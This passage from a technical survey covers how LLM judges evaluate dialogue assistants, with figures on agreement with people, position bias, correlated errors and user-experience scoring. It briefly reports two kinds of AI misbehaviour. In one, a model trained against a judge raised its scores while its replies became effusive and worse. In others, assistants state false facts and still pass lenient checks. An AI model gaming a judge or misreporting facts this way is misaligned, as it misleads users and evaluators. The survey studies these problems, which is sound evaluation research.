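Scoring each turn can catch errors that end-of-conversation measures miss. In one restaurant conversation, the assistant says a suitable place exists, although the database search returned nothing. Later turns hide the mistake, and the conversation gets full marks on Inform and Success, two standard measures of whether the system ultimately provided a correct venue and the requested details. In another conversation, from the τ-Bench benchmark, the assistant claims there are 12 T-shirts when there are 10. It passes because the benchmark's program only checks that the right text appears somewhere in the assistant's output.

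To validate the judge, nine people rated 490 turns. On backend knowledge, the judge's agreement with them was 0.50 on Randolph's kappa, which uses the same 1/k correction as the previous section. With five labels, this means the judge and the human gave the same score about 60% of the time. In an earlier round, ten people rated the same five conversations, and their kappa with one another was 0.63, or about 70% agreement. The judge therefore seems to agree with people somewhat less than people agree with one another, although five conversations are too few to measure human agreement well.

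In that earlier round, nearly 90% of the human scores were 4 or 5. If the 490 turns had the same pattern, with 4s and 5s equally common, two raters who picked scores at random in those proportions would agree about 41% of the time. Cohen's kappa would then be (0.60 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.32. A sample with so few bad replies is also a weak test of whether the judge catches serious errors.

Another limitation is that the database result comes from the assistant's own query. Suppose assistant A looked up the policy for the shop's branch in another country and found 60 days. Its reply would agree with the result, and the judge could give it a 5 for backend knowledge.

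### Evidence the judge finds for itself

The judge has to do its own search to catch an error like that. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for systems that research questions on the web, an Extractor pulls names, prices and links out of an answer. A Verifier opens the cited page and checks whether it supports each statement.

A human evaluator repeated 720 of these yes/no checks and disagreed with the judge on 35. One of the judge's developers then reviewed the disagreements with the evaluator. They attributed 27 to the evaluator's mistakes, 7 to the judge's, and 1 to two sources giving different years. This makes the judge about 99% accurate. The true figure is probably a little lower, because nobody reviewed the 685 checks on which the evaluator and the judge agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of them. Each of the 130 tasks also needed its own checking script, which people refined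 by hand, and writing the tasks and scripts took at least 1,000 hours.

Judges without such tailored scripts do less well. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 tasks in web search, data systems and office software for which a judge needs evidence from outside the transcript. Judges with tools beat judges without them by 0.13 F1 on average, but still reached only 0.72. The team ran the tool-using judges on GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to save money, so today's best models would probably do better.

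### Why yes/no questions are easier to agree on

Two graders may both notice that 60 days is wrong and still give A's reply a 2 and a 4 out of 10, because one gives more credit for friendliness. If they are asked instead whether the reply gives the correct return period, both will answer no. The person who wrote that question has already decided what matters, which is often the hardest part of grading.

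*Audio MultiChallenge* breaks an ideal final reply to each of its 452 spoken conversations into separate yes/no requirements, 1,712 in total. Human graders and six LLM judges marked whether one reply per conversation met each requirement. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, with OpenAI's o4-mini the highest. These are much higher than TD-Eval's, but the yes/no format may explain only part of the gap because the replies and the versions of kappa differ. The judges read the replies as text, so their kappas don't measure how well they would judge a voice.

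A reply in this benchmark has to meet every requirement, so small judging errors add up. The judge agreed with people on 93% of single requirements. If its errors are independent, it will agree on all four requirements of a typical reply only about 75% of the time (0.93⁴). Lists of requirements may also favour long replies, which have more chances to mention the right things. The lists included items such as "Avoids mentioning leather products" to counter this, but models that wrote longer replies still met more requirements. The team read the replies of the high-scoring Gemini models and found no evidence that length was the main reason for their scores.

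A list of requirements also covers only what its writer thought of. A reply could meet the requirement "States that the customer has 30 days" and also promise free return postage that the shop doesn't offer. Extracting claims from the reply would catch the invented offer but could miss an omission, such as a failure to mention that the shop won't take back worn shoes, so a thorough check needs both methods.

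### Evidence-seeking judges on standard benchmarks

You et al. found no uniform advantage for agentic judges after comparing five of them with three ordinary judges. They used JudgeBench and two other sets of paired answers, RewardBench and RM-Bench. RewardBench covers general preferences in chat, safety and reasoning, while RM-Bench tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors when the style of the answers varies. The numbers below are percentages.

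| Judge | Type | Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agentic | TIR-Judge-8B | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | Qwen3-8B | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | Qwen3-8B | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agentic | Themis-7B | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
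| Think-RM | Ordinary | Think-RM-7B | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1 | Ordinary | RM-R1-Distill-7B | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| RRM | Ordinary | RRM-7B | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |

TIR-Judge leads clearly on RM-Bench but is one point behind RM-R1 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, so one point is about six pairs and could easily be noise. The other four agentic judges score below all three ordinary judges on both benchmarks.

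The judges differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that seeking evidence is useless. The three ordinary judges and TIR-Judge were trained specifically for judging, while Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent run on the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. The survey gives no score for Qwen3-8B by itself, but *Reliability without Validity* reports a JudgeBench kappa of 0.29 for it, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 65% if the two labels were equally common. Multi-Agent Verification scored 44.8%, so the method may have made the model worse, but the two tests may also have scored the pairs differently. Some of the scores in the survey's table come from the original papers and others were produced for the survey, which adds to the uncertainty.

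Some of the agentic judges don't look anything up either. Multi-Agent Verification uses a separate checker for each aspect of an answer and adds up their approvals. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced TIR-Judge, which writes and runs code. This helps it check a calculation, but not find a shop's returns policy.

Even TIR-Judge's lead on RM-Bench may come more from its training than from running code. It is about 11 points ahead of the best ordinary judge on the chat questions, where there is usually little to compute. But it is about 11 points behind on the mathematics questions in JudgeBench, where running code should help most.

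Judging fixed pairs of answers also seldom requires outside evidence, but much of the evidence required by the tests from Sanayei and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues lies outside the reply. Those tests are the better guide for a shop whose customers mostly ask about policies and orders.

### How a check can go wrong

A judge can extract the wrong claim. If it reduces A's reply to "the shop accepts returns", that claim will match the policy and the 60 days will go unchecked. You et al. call this kind of problem "upstream lock-in", because an error in an early step constrains every later one.

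The search can also fail, for example by turning up last year's policy. Of the seven errors that *Mind2Web 2* attributes to its judge, four occurred because the automated retrieval couldn't reach relevant text in a collapsed section of a web page. In the other three, the Verifier was too strict or too lenient.

A judge may also find the right page and misread it. For example, if a policy allows 30 days for shoes and 60 for coats, the judge may use the line about coats to answer a question about shoes. SAURON's separate verifier offers some protection against misreadings. In a test on 637 pairs of tasks, with a fault planted in one task of each pair, SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean versions. But the verifier checks whether a claim matches its source, so it will accept the investigator's correct report that the policy gives 60 days for coats. The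 error can then only be caught in the final step. A mistaken verdict that cites a real policy may be more convincing than a score alone, although the citation also makes it easier for a person to find the error.

Sometimes the judge finds no usable evidence. SAURON marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before reaching a verdict. *VeriCUA* (2026), which checks agents that operate computers, can instead abstain. Abstaining seems better for the shop, because otherwise a broken link to the returns policy would look like a sudden rise in wrong answers. The shop should then track how often the judge abstains as well as how often it is right, since a judge that skips hard cases will look more accurate than it is.

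## Comparing the answers of different systems

Even without the returns policy, a judge such as the phone framework's semantic verification agent can detect that two assistants give conflicting answers. Over many questions, comparing replies can also show which assistant is better overall.

### What counts as inconsistent

Two systems are consistent with each other if they complete the task equally well and their replies are compatible. The wording can differ. If the customer's shoes arrived on 14 April and B tells her "30 days", a judge might compare that reply with four others like this:

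| Other assistant's reply | Compatible with "30 days"? | Error label |
|---|---|---|
| "Until 14 May" | Yes | None |
| "30 days, if you haven't worn them" | Yes | Possible omission by B |
| "60 days" | No | Factual mistake in at least one reply |
| "Please contact the shop" | Yes | Other assistant did not complete the task |

Inconsistency between systems differs from a system contradicting itself, which a judge can detect without seeing any other assistant. A judge can also contradict itself, for example by preferring whichever of two replies comes first. This shows a weakness in the judge but very little about the assistants.

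### One comparison, step by step

The evaluator sends both assistants the same input under the same conditions, since a change of location or date could change the right answer. The judge receives the question and the two replies, with neutral labels on the replies so that brand names don't influence the result. It decides whether the replies are compatible, picks the better one or calls a tie, and labels any error. The evaluator then repeats the call with the order of the replies swapped.

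The second call is necessary because many judges favour whichever answer is in a certain position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). A judge choosing at random would do this on 50% of pairs.

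The bias can also favour the second reply. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave verdicts that depended on the order of the replies in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose whichever reply came second, and in only one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and a much weaker position preference. *Reliability without Validity* reports almost no position bias for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MT-Bench. An evaluator therefore can't apply one standard correction to every judge.

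If a judge's verdict reverses when the order of the two replies is swapped, one of the two calls must have picked the better reply, but the evaluator can't tell which. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench. With the replies in their original order, the judges were right on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after swapping, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it reversed.

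When a judge reverses its verdict after the replies swap positions, evaluators often record a tie. This is reasonable for a ranking, but it hides a difference that matters to developers. A judge that returns a tie in both orders probably rates the replies as equal, while a reversal means that position affected the verdict more than content did. Counting the two cases separately requires no extra judgments.

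Comparing every pair of systems takes many calls. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the eight assistants in the phone study make 28 pairs. Judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls per prompt, compared with 8 for scoring each reply by itself.

Comparing every system with one fixed opponent requires fewer calls, at 14 per prompt for eight systems. But *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that the resulting ranking can change with the choice of opponent. The paper proposes matching a new system mainly with opponents of similar strength, as in Swiss chess tournaments. Adding an eighth system then takes 3 sets of comparisons instead of 7.

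### From verdicts to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise verdicts into a ranking. It gives each system i a positive strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Evaluators usually convert the strengths to Elo points, the scale that chess players use:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(θᵢ / θⱼ)

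If B beats A in 60 comparisons out of 100, the ratio of their strengths is 60/40 = 1.5, and B's lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. With only 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is nearly 10 percentage points, so the true lead could be from about 3 to 144 points.

The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has run. If B beats A 60% of the time and A beats a third assistant, C, 60% of the time, the two gaps add up to about 141 points, and B should beat C about 69% of the time. If the judge prefers C to B, no set of strengths can fit all three results.

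Ratings are relative, so the top assistant out of eight could still give many customers the wrong return period.

### An arena for whole dialogues

Acikgoz and colleagues use Elo ratings to compare whole dialogues in TD-Eval. They argue that small differences in turn scores, such as 4.2 against 4.0, don't show how well an assistant recovers from mistakes or meets the user's goal. The judge reads two assistants' conversations about the same goal, considers the three dimensions from the turn-level scoring, and answers "Conversation A", "Conversation B" or "Equal". Every assistant starts at 1000 points, and a surprising win changes the ratings more than an expected one.

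The paper reports two sets of ratings for its seven assistants. These are the four that appear in both:

| Assistant's model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Rating in the leaderboard | Rating in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,237 | 216 | 35 | 1280 | 1514 |
| GPT-4o | 861 | 581 | 46 | 1107 | 1055 |
| Mistral Large | 659 | 785 | 44 | 989 | 1069 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 708 | 718 | 62 | 961 | 1020 |

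The wins, losses and ties come from the leaderboard, where each assistant has 1,488 results. In the paper's text, Claude has only 600 matchups. That total would match 100 dialogues against each of six opponents, so the text may cover only the 100 dialogues from MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about restaurants, hotels and travel. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Claude comes first in both the text and the leaderboard, but the order below it is less certain. Mistral Large is second in the text and fourth in the leaderboard, where it ranks above Llama despite having fewer wins and more losses. This may be because Elo processes one result at a time, so the order of the comparisons affects the final ratings. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results together, and would put Llama above Mistral if every pair of assistants were compared equally often.

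The human raters in this study scored dialogues from 1 to 5 and never chose between two dialogues, so there is no direct evidence that people would agree with the arena's verdicts. Acikgoz and colleagues also don't mention swapping the order of the conversations.

### What agreement between systems is worth

If two assistants each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question but are still right only 80% of the time, so their agreement adds no information.

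Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the rate of shared errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With both error rates at 20%, it gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Systems agree | Right when they agree | Share of questions with an error that disagreement reveals |
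|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 89% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 86% | 57% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, with any reasoning mode turned off. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, the correlation between a pair's judgments of false claims averaged 0.25. When a typical pair of models both accepted a claim, it was false 8–37% of the time on three of the datasets, and less than 3% of the time on simple factual statements, such as comparisons of two numbers.

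Choosing models from different companies helped only a little, and each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the activations another way.

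Models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement on a question with several possible answers is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent and therefore often different. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

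A legal benchmark may be closer to the shop's situation, because the right answer depends on local rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An evaluator who used the majority answer as a reference would sometimes mark the best model wrong when it was right.

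The same problem can occur with return periods. If two assistants don't have the shop's policy, both may guess 30 days because many shops allow 30. If the shop allows 60, the assistants would then agree on the wrong answer.

Adding more assistants helps only if they don't all fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that on open-ended tasks, mainly mathematics and code, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

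Agreement among one assistant's repeated answers to the same question is even weaker evidence that they are correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each graduate-level science question. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

The judge may also share the assistants' errors. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. If the judge also treats 30 days as normal, it will have no basis for questioning the two assistants' answers.

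Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. An evaluator could ask each assistant "Can I still return shoes after 45 days?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is it too late to return shoes after 45 days?" If both assistants answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The check misses some shared errors, however, because an assistant that consistently applies the wrong return period will pass.

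Disagreement is therefore more useful to the shop than agreement. The shop can send every question the assistants disagree on to a judge with access to the policy, along with a random sample of the questions they agree on. The sample would show how often the assistants share an error.

### Cycles and conflicting scores

A judge's verdicts may be inconsistent even after an evaluator runs both orders. Suppose assistant C gives the correct answer of 30 days but buries it in a long reply. A judge might prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its accuracy. Each choice is understandable, but together they form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking.

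Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, used as the judge, gave inconsistent preferences among three systems on 4% of prompts when the systems differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21–23% of prompts, however close the systems were. But when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair of 20 models in both orders, the models' win rates across all prompts contained no cycles.

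Newer judges are still inconsistent when answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare pairs of answers from a set of six that one model had written to the same question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of these difficult pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. People were inconsistent more often, at about 33% on complex tasks, so some of the inconsistency probably reflects answers that are nearly equal. Feng and colleagues think judges also change their criteria from pair to pair, as in the example with A, B and C. Having the judge write a rubric first reduced the inconsistency after swaps by 16%.

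A judge's scores can also conflict with its comparisons. It might give A a 4 and B a 3, then prefer B when it sees them together. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often this happens, and also how often a set of five replies contains a cycle or ties that contradict one another. For instance, A may tie with B and B with C, while A beats C. Their remedy reduced both problems:

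| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons | After remedy | Sets of five with a cycle or contradictory ties | After remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The conflict rates include cases where the judge gives two replies the same score but prefers one when comparing them. With only five possible scores, this is bound to happen fairly often. Contradictory ties also account for most of the problems in the sets of five, and the ordinary method creates extra ties by recording every reversal as a tie.

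The remedy uses the probabilities that the judge model assigns to each possible verdict. For scores, the model rates each reply out of 100, and the final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. On a five-point scale, for example, a reply with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 would score 4.4, while a reply with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3 would score 3.6. With a single rating, both would probably get a 4.

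For comparisons, the method adds up the probabilities from both orders and chooses the outcome with the largest total:

| Outcome | A shown first | B shown first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B better | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Tie | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The usual rule would record a tie here because the winner changed with the order, but TrustJudge chooses B.

Accuracy improved much less than consistency. GPT-4o's agreement with the reference comparisons rose from 78.7% to 81.5%, and Llama 70B's from 80.4% to 81.6%. A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer reply would never produce a cycle. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

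### Testing judges with a planted flaw

To test whether a judge picks the better conversation for the right reason, an evaluator needs pairs of conversations with a known difference. *RankJudge* creates them by having GPT-5.5 write two conversations about the same documents and plant one flaw in one turn of one conversation. In the other conversation, the assistant faces a similar difficulty and handles it well. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer to a question that the documents don't cover, the assistant in the good conversation also gets such a question but replies that it doesn't know. The judge therefore can't find the worse conversation just by looking for the harder question.

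A judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The benchmark then fits a Bradley–Terry model that treats each judgment as a match between a judge and a conversation pair, and uses it to rate each judge's skill and each pair's difficulty. The 21 judges' ratings ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Weaker judges often mislabeled other flaws as "evasion", and the weakest overused that label by about 42 percentage points.

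GPT-5.5 came second, but it had also written and checked the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh place and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. A developer who tests judges on synthetic conversations should therefore exclude the model that wrote them from the ranking, or at least use a second model to generate conversations.

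The benchmark has no separate category for simple factual errors, because its designers wanted flaws typical of longer conversations. It therefore doesn't directly test whether a judge would prefer B's curt answer of 30 days to A's friendly answer of 60 days.

Judges that do well at comparing conversations aren't always the best at scoring them individually. When *RankJudge* had the judges score each conversation from 1 to 10, the resulting ranking of judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the ranking based on comparisons. A developer should choose a judge based on how well it performs in the format it will be used for.

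### Why ranking systems is easier than scoring one conversation

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) tested coding assistants that had to learn the details of a software problem by talking to a simulated user. People and a judge based on Gemma 4 31B each rated 30 dialogues from each of 12 systems on a three-point scale for naturalness and coherence.

| Criterion | Weighted kappa on single dialogues | System pairs ranked correctly |
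|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.70 | 100% of 42 |
| Coherence | 0.51 | 84.3% of 51 |

On naturalness, the judge ordered 100% of the counted pairs of systems as people did, even though it often disagreed with them about individual dialogues. Of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 systems, King and Flanigan counted only those whose human ratings differed significantly. This is fair because nobody knows the right order for the other pairs, but it leaves out the closest comparisons. The result shows that the judge can detect differences that are already clear to people after 30 dialogues.

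Averaging explains most of the gap between the two measures. Suppose B is really half a point better than A on a five-point scale, and the judge's error on each conversation has a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, B will score higher about 64% of the time with one conversation from each assistant, and about 97% of the time with the average of 30 from each.

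*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) shows the same effect in repeated comparisons. One judge changed its verdict on about 3% of items between runs with identical settings, yet the same system won all ten runs. However, the two systems differed clearly in strength, and the winner could have varied between runs if they had been more evenly matched.

A judge that scores every assistant too low by the same amount will still rank them correctly, so individual scores are attractive for ranking when calls are expensive. King and Flanigan needed 12 scores per prompt and criterion, while comparing every pair in both orders would have taken 132 calls.

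Averaging doesn't remove a bias that favours one system. If A's warm style raises its scores, or if the judge comes from the same company as A's model, the judge may overrate A in every conversation. Judging more conversations would then only make the shop more confident in the wrong ranking.

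## Judging the user's experience

Assistant A's friendly wording should not raise its score for accuracy, but it is a good reason for a higher score for user experience, which the third tier judges. Judges often agree with people less on this tier than on the others, as in the phone framework, where the experience agent's agreement was 57.78%. The cause could be a weak judge, missing information, or disagreement among the people themselves.

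### What the judge is asked and what it can't see

User experience covers several dimensions, and a transcript leaves out something relevant to each of them:

| Dimension | Typical question | Often missing from the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Would the user be happy with this? | What she wanted and expected |
| Naturalness | Does it sound like a person talking? | Voice and timing |
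| Tone | Is it polite and right for the situation? | Voice, and what this user finds polite |
| Empathy | Does it respond to how the user feels? | How she actually feels |
| Effort | How much did she have to repeat or correct? | Long silences and interruptions |

Suppose one customer bought her shoes yesterday and is in a hurry, and another bought hers 40 days ago. Both ask how long they have to return them, and B tells both "30 days". The first customer may be delighted and the second annoyed, but the judge is given the same words for both and has no basis for scoring them differently. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) therefore aims to estimate what a specific user expects rather than what the average user would like.

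For voice assistants, Singh and colleagues note that text transcripts make it hard to evaluate missed response windows, overlapping speech and failed attempts to interrupt. For example, a kind reply that comes after five seconds of silence looks the same in a transcript as an immediate one.

### Ratings by users and by outsiders

Human satisfaction ratings can come from the person who had the conversation or from an annotator who reads it afterwards. Researchers mostly use annotators because they are easier to recruit and several of them can rate the same conversation. But *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) points out that this practice assumes an outsider can infer a user's perceptions from a transcript, which is largely untested.

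*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a computer, compared a simulated user's satisfaction ratings with those of outside annotators. A language model played the user, knew everything the user needed from the task, and rated its own satisfaction from 1 to 5. Two human annotators rated the same outputs from the dialogue, the final answer and the open browser tabs, without seeing the hidden task. Each annotator gave the same score as the simulated user only about 37% of the time. The simulated user's ratings also distinguished successful outputs from failed ones better than the annotators' ratings did. A simulated user cannot replace a real one, but the result suggests that it matters a lot whether the rater knows what the user needed.

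Giving the judge more background doesn't necessarily solve this. The four judges in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* had access to the same research papers and actions as the users, along with six worked examples, but did no better than always guessing "liked". The test was hard because, for each disliked output, the researchers included the liked output closest to it in style.

### Agreement by dimension

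Most published agreement figures concern outside annotators. Three studies from 2026 report correlations for separate dimensions, on quite different kinds of conversation.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge that compares a model's guess at the next line of an everyday conversation with what the person really said. The test used 50 samples that people had annotated. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used six people and a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, to rate 60 customer-service conversations. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three people and GPT-4o to rate 70 conversations in which a simulated user became increasingly upset or tried to justify bad behaviour.

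| Study | Dimension | Judge's correlation with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Intentionality | 0.34 | Not reported |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Style | 0.35 | Not reported |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Similar meaning | Above 0.5 | Not reported |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Complete information | Above 0.5 | Not reported |
| Winata and colleagues | Coherence | 0.46 | 0.69 |
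| Winata and colleagues | Helpfulness | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Deng and colleagues | Empathy | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Deng and colleagues | Respectful tone | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Deng and colleagues | Specificity and engagement | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Deng and colleagues | Ethical guidance | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The figures in the last column are not comparable across studies. Winata and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two raters and gives partial credit for near misses. Deng and colleagues report the reliability of the average of three raters, which is always higher than the reliability of a single rater.

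The results from Gandhi and colleagues fit the usual expectation that LLM judges assess content better than style. But with 50 samples, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.56, so the difference could be partly noise.

Training on even the content scores made replies worse. Gandhi and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the judge and rewarded another copy of it for high scores on meaning and completeness. The copy's scores rose steadily, but its replies became long and effusive. Before this training, people preferred the model's line to the real one in 36.5% of 100 comparisons, and afterwards they preferred it in none. Tuning an assistant to score well with an experience judge would probably have a similar effect.

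Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with people most on empathy and respectful tone and least on ethical guidance, contrary to the expectation that subjective qualities are the hardest to judge. The team attributes the weak result on ethics partly to lower agreement among people, but in their data people agreed slightly more on ethical guidance than on tone. A more likely explanation is that empathy and politeness are easy to see in the wording, while judging ethical guidance requires working out what the user is trying to justify and whether the reply deals with it.

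A lack of variation in scores may have lowered the correlations in *T1-BENCH*. Its judge gave 11 of the 12 assistants an average above 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness. If nearly every conversation gets a 5, a few small differences determine the ranking. Assistants with high scores also failed often. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.98 for helpfulness, but its estimated chance of completing a task exactly as specified in all three attempts was only 34%.

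Singh and colleagues found that LLM judges and people differed widely on a measure that sounds almost objective. Their "User Experience Score" rises when users have to repeat, correct or restate things, so a higher score means a worse experience. Across the telecom and retail conversations, human annotators' scores averaged 0.22, while those from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 averaged between 0.43 and 0.48. The three annotators' averages never differed by more than 0.06 in any test condition, so disagreement among them probably doesn't explain the gap. The LLM judges may have counted ordinary confirmations as repetitions. Halving their scores would bring their averages close to the human average, but the paper compares only averages, so it doesn't show whether the judges gave high scores to the same conversations as the annotators did.

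The three human annotators disagreed on another measure of effort, the number of turns an assistant needs to recover from an error. In one telecom condition, their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns. No judge could match all three, and a more precise definition of recovery would probably help more than a better model.

### Accuracy and experience in voice agents

A team could skip the third tier, the user-experience judge, if good answers always made for good conversations. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do on 12 voice agents. A simulated caller with a goal and a personality spoke to each agent in 213 scenarios about flights, healthcare staffing and IT support, with five attempts at each.

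An attempt passes on accuracy if the database ends up exactly right, the agent stays faithful to its instructions and data, and it speaks important details such as confirmation codes correctly. It passes on experience if the agent takes its turns at the right time, keeps the conversation moving and is concise. Every component has to meet its own threshold, so replying quickly can't make up for rambling.

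No agent passed more than half of its attempts on accuracy and also more than half on experience. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which takes in speech and produces speech directly, came closest with 47% and 57%. The contrast was greatest among the seven agents that chain together a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser:

| Language model in the chain | Passed on accuracy | Passed on experience | Mean turn-taking score | Mean progression score |
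|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 1% | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 11% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21% | 21% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 21% | 27% | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Accurate agents can still give a poor experience here, mostly because of timing. The three most accurate agents in the table took over five seconds on average to reply when they had to look something up. The progression score, which an LLM judge gives for moving the conversation forward without repetition, tends to rise with accuracy. Across these seven agents, the Spearman correlation with accuracy is 0.75 for progression and −0.75 for turn-taking. Seven agents are too few for precise figures, but the opposite signs matter because a program computes the turn-taking score from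 timestamps. A judge that reads only the transcript would miss the main reason these agents failed on experience.

The size of the gap depends on the team's choices. The threshold for turn-taking was 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the other two components, and the agents ran with default settings, which a developer could change to make them faster. No real caller rated the conversations.

The LLM judges did well on their part of the work. Their kappa with trained linguists was 0.85 on progression, compared with 0.77 among the linguists themselves. On conciseness, both kappas were about 0.82. The narrow questions probably helped, as with the yes/no checks of correctness.

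In text conversations, too, satisfaction can differ from accuracy, even when the judge's ratings closely match people's. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated their satisfaction with 150 customer-service transcripts. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with Claude Opus 4.8's, 0.83 with GPT-5.5's and 0.85 with each other's. Yet the assistant had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfactory, about the same failure rate as in the whole sample. Assistant A would score well on satisfaction, because its customer leaves happy and discovers the problem only when she tries to return her shoes on day 45.

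### Comparing the judge with one more person

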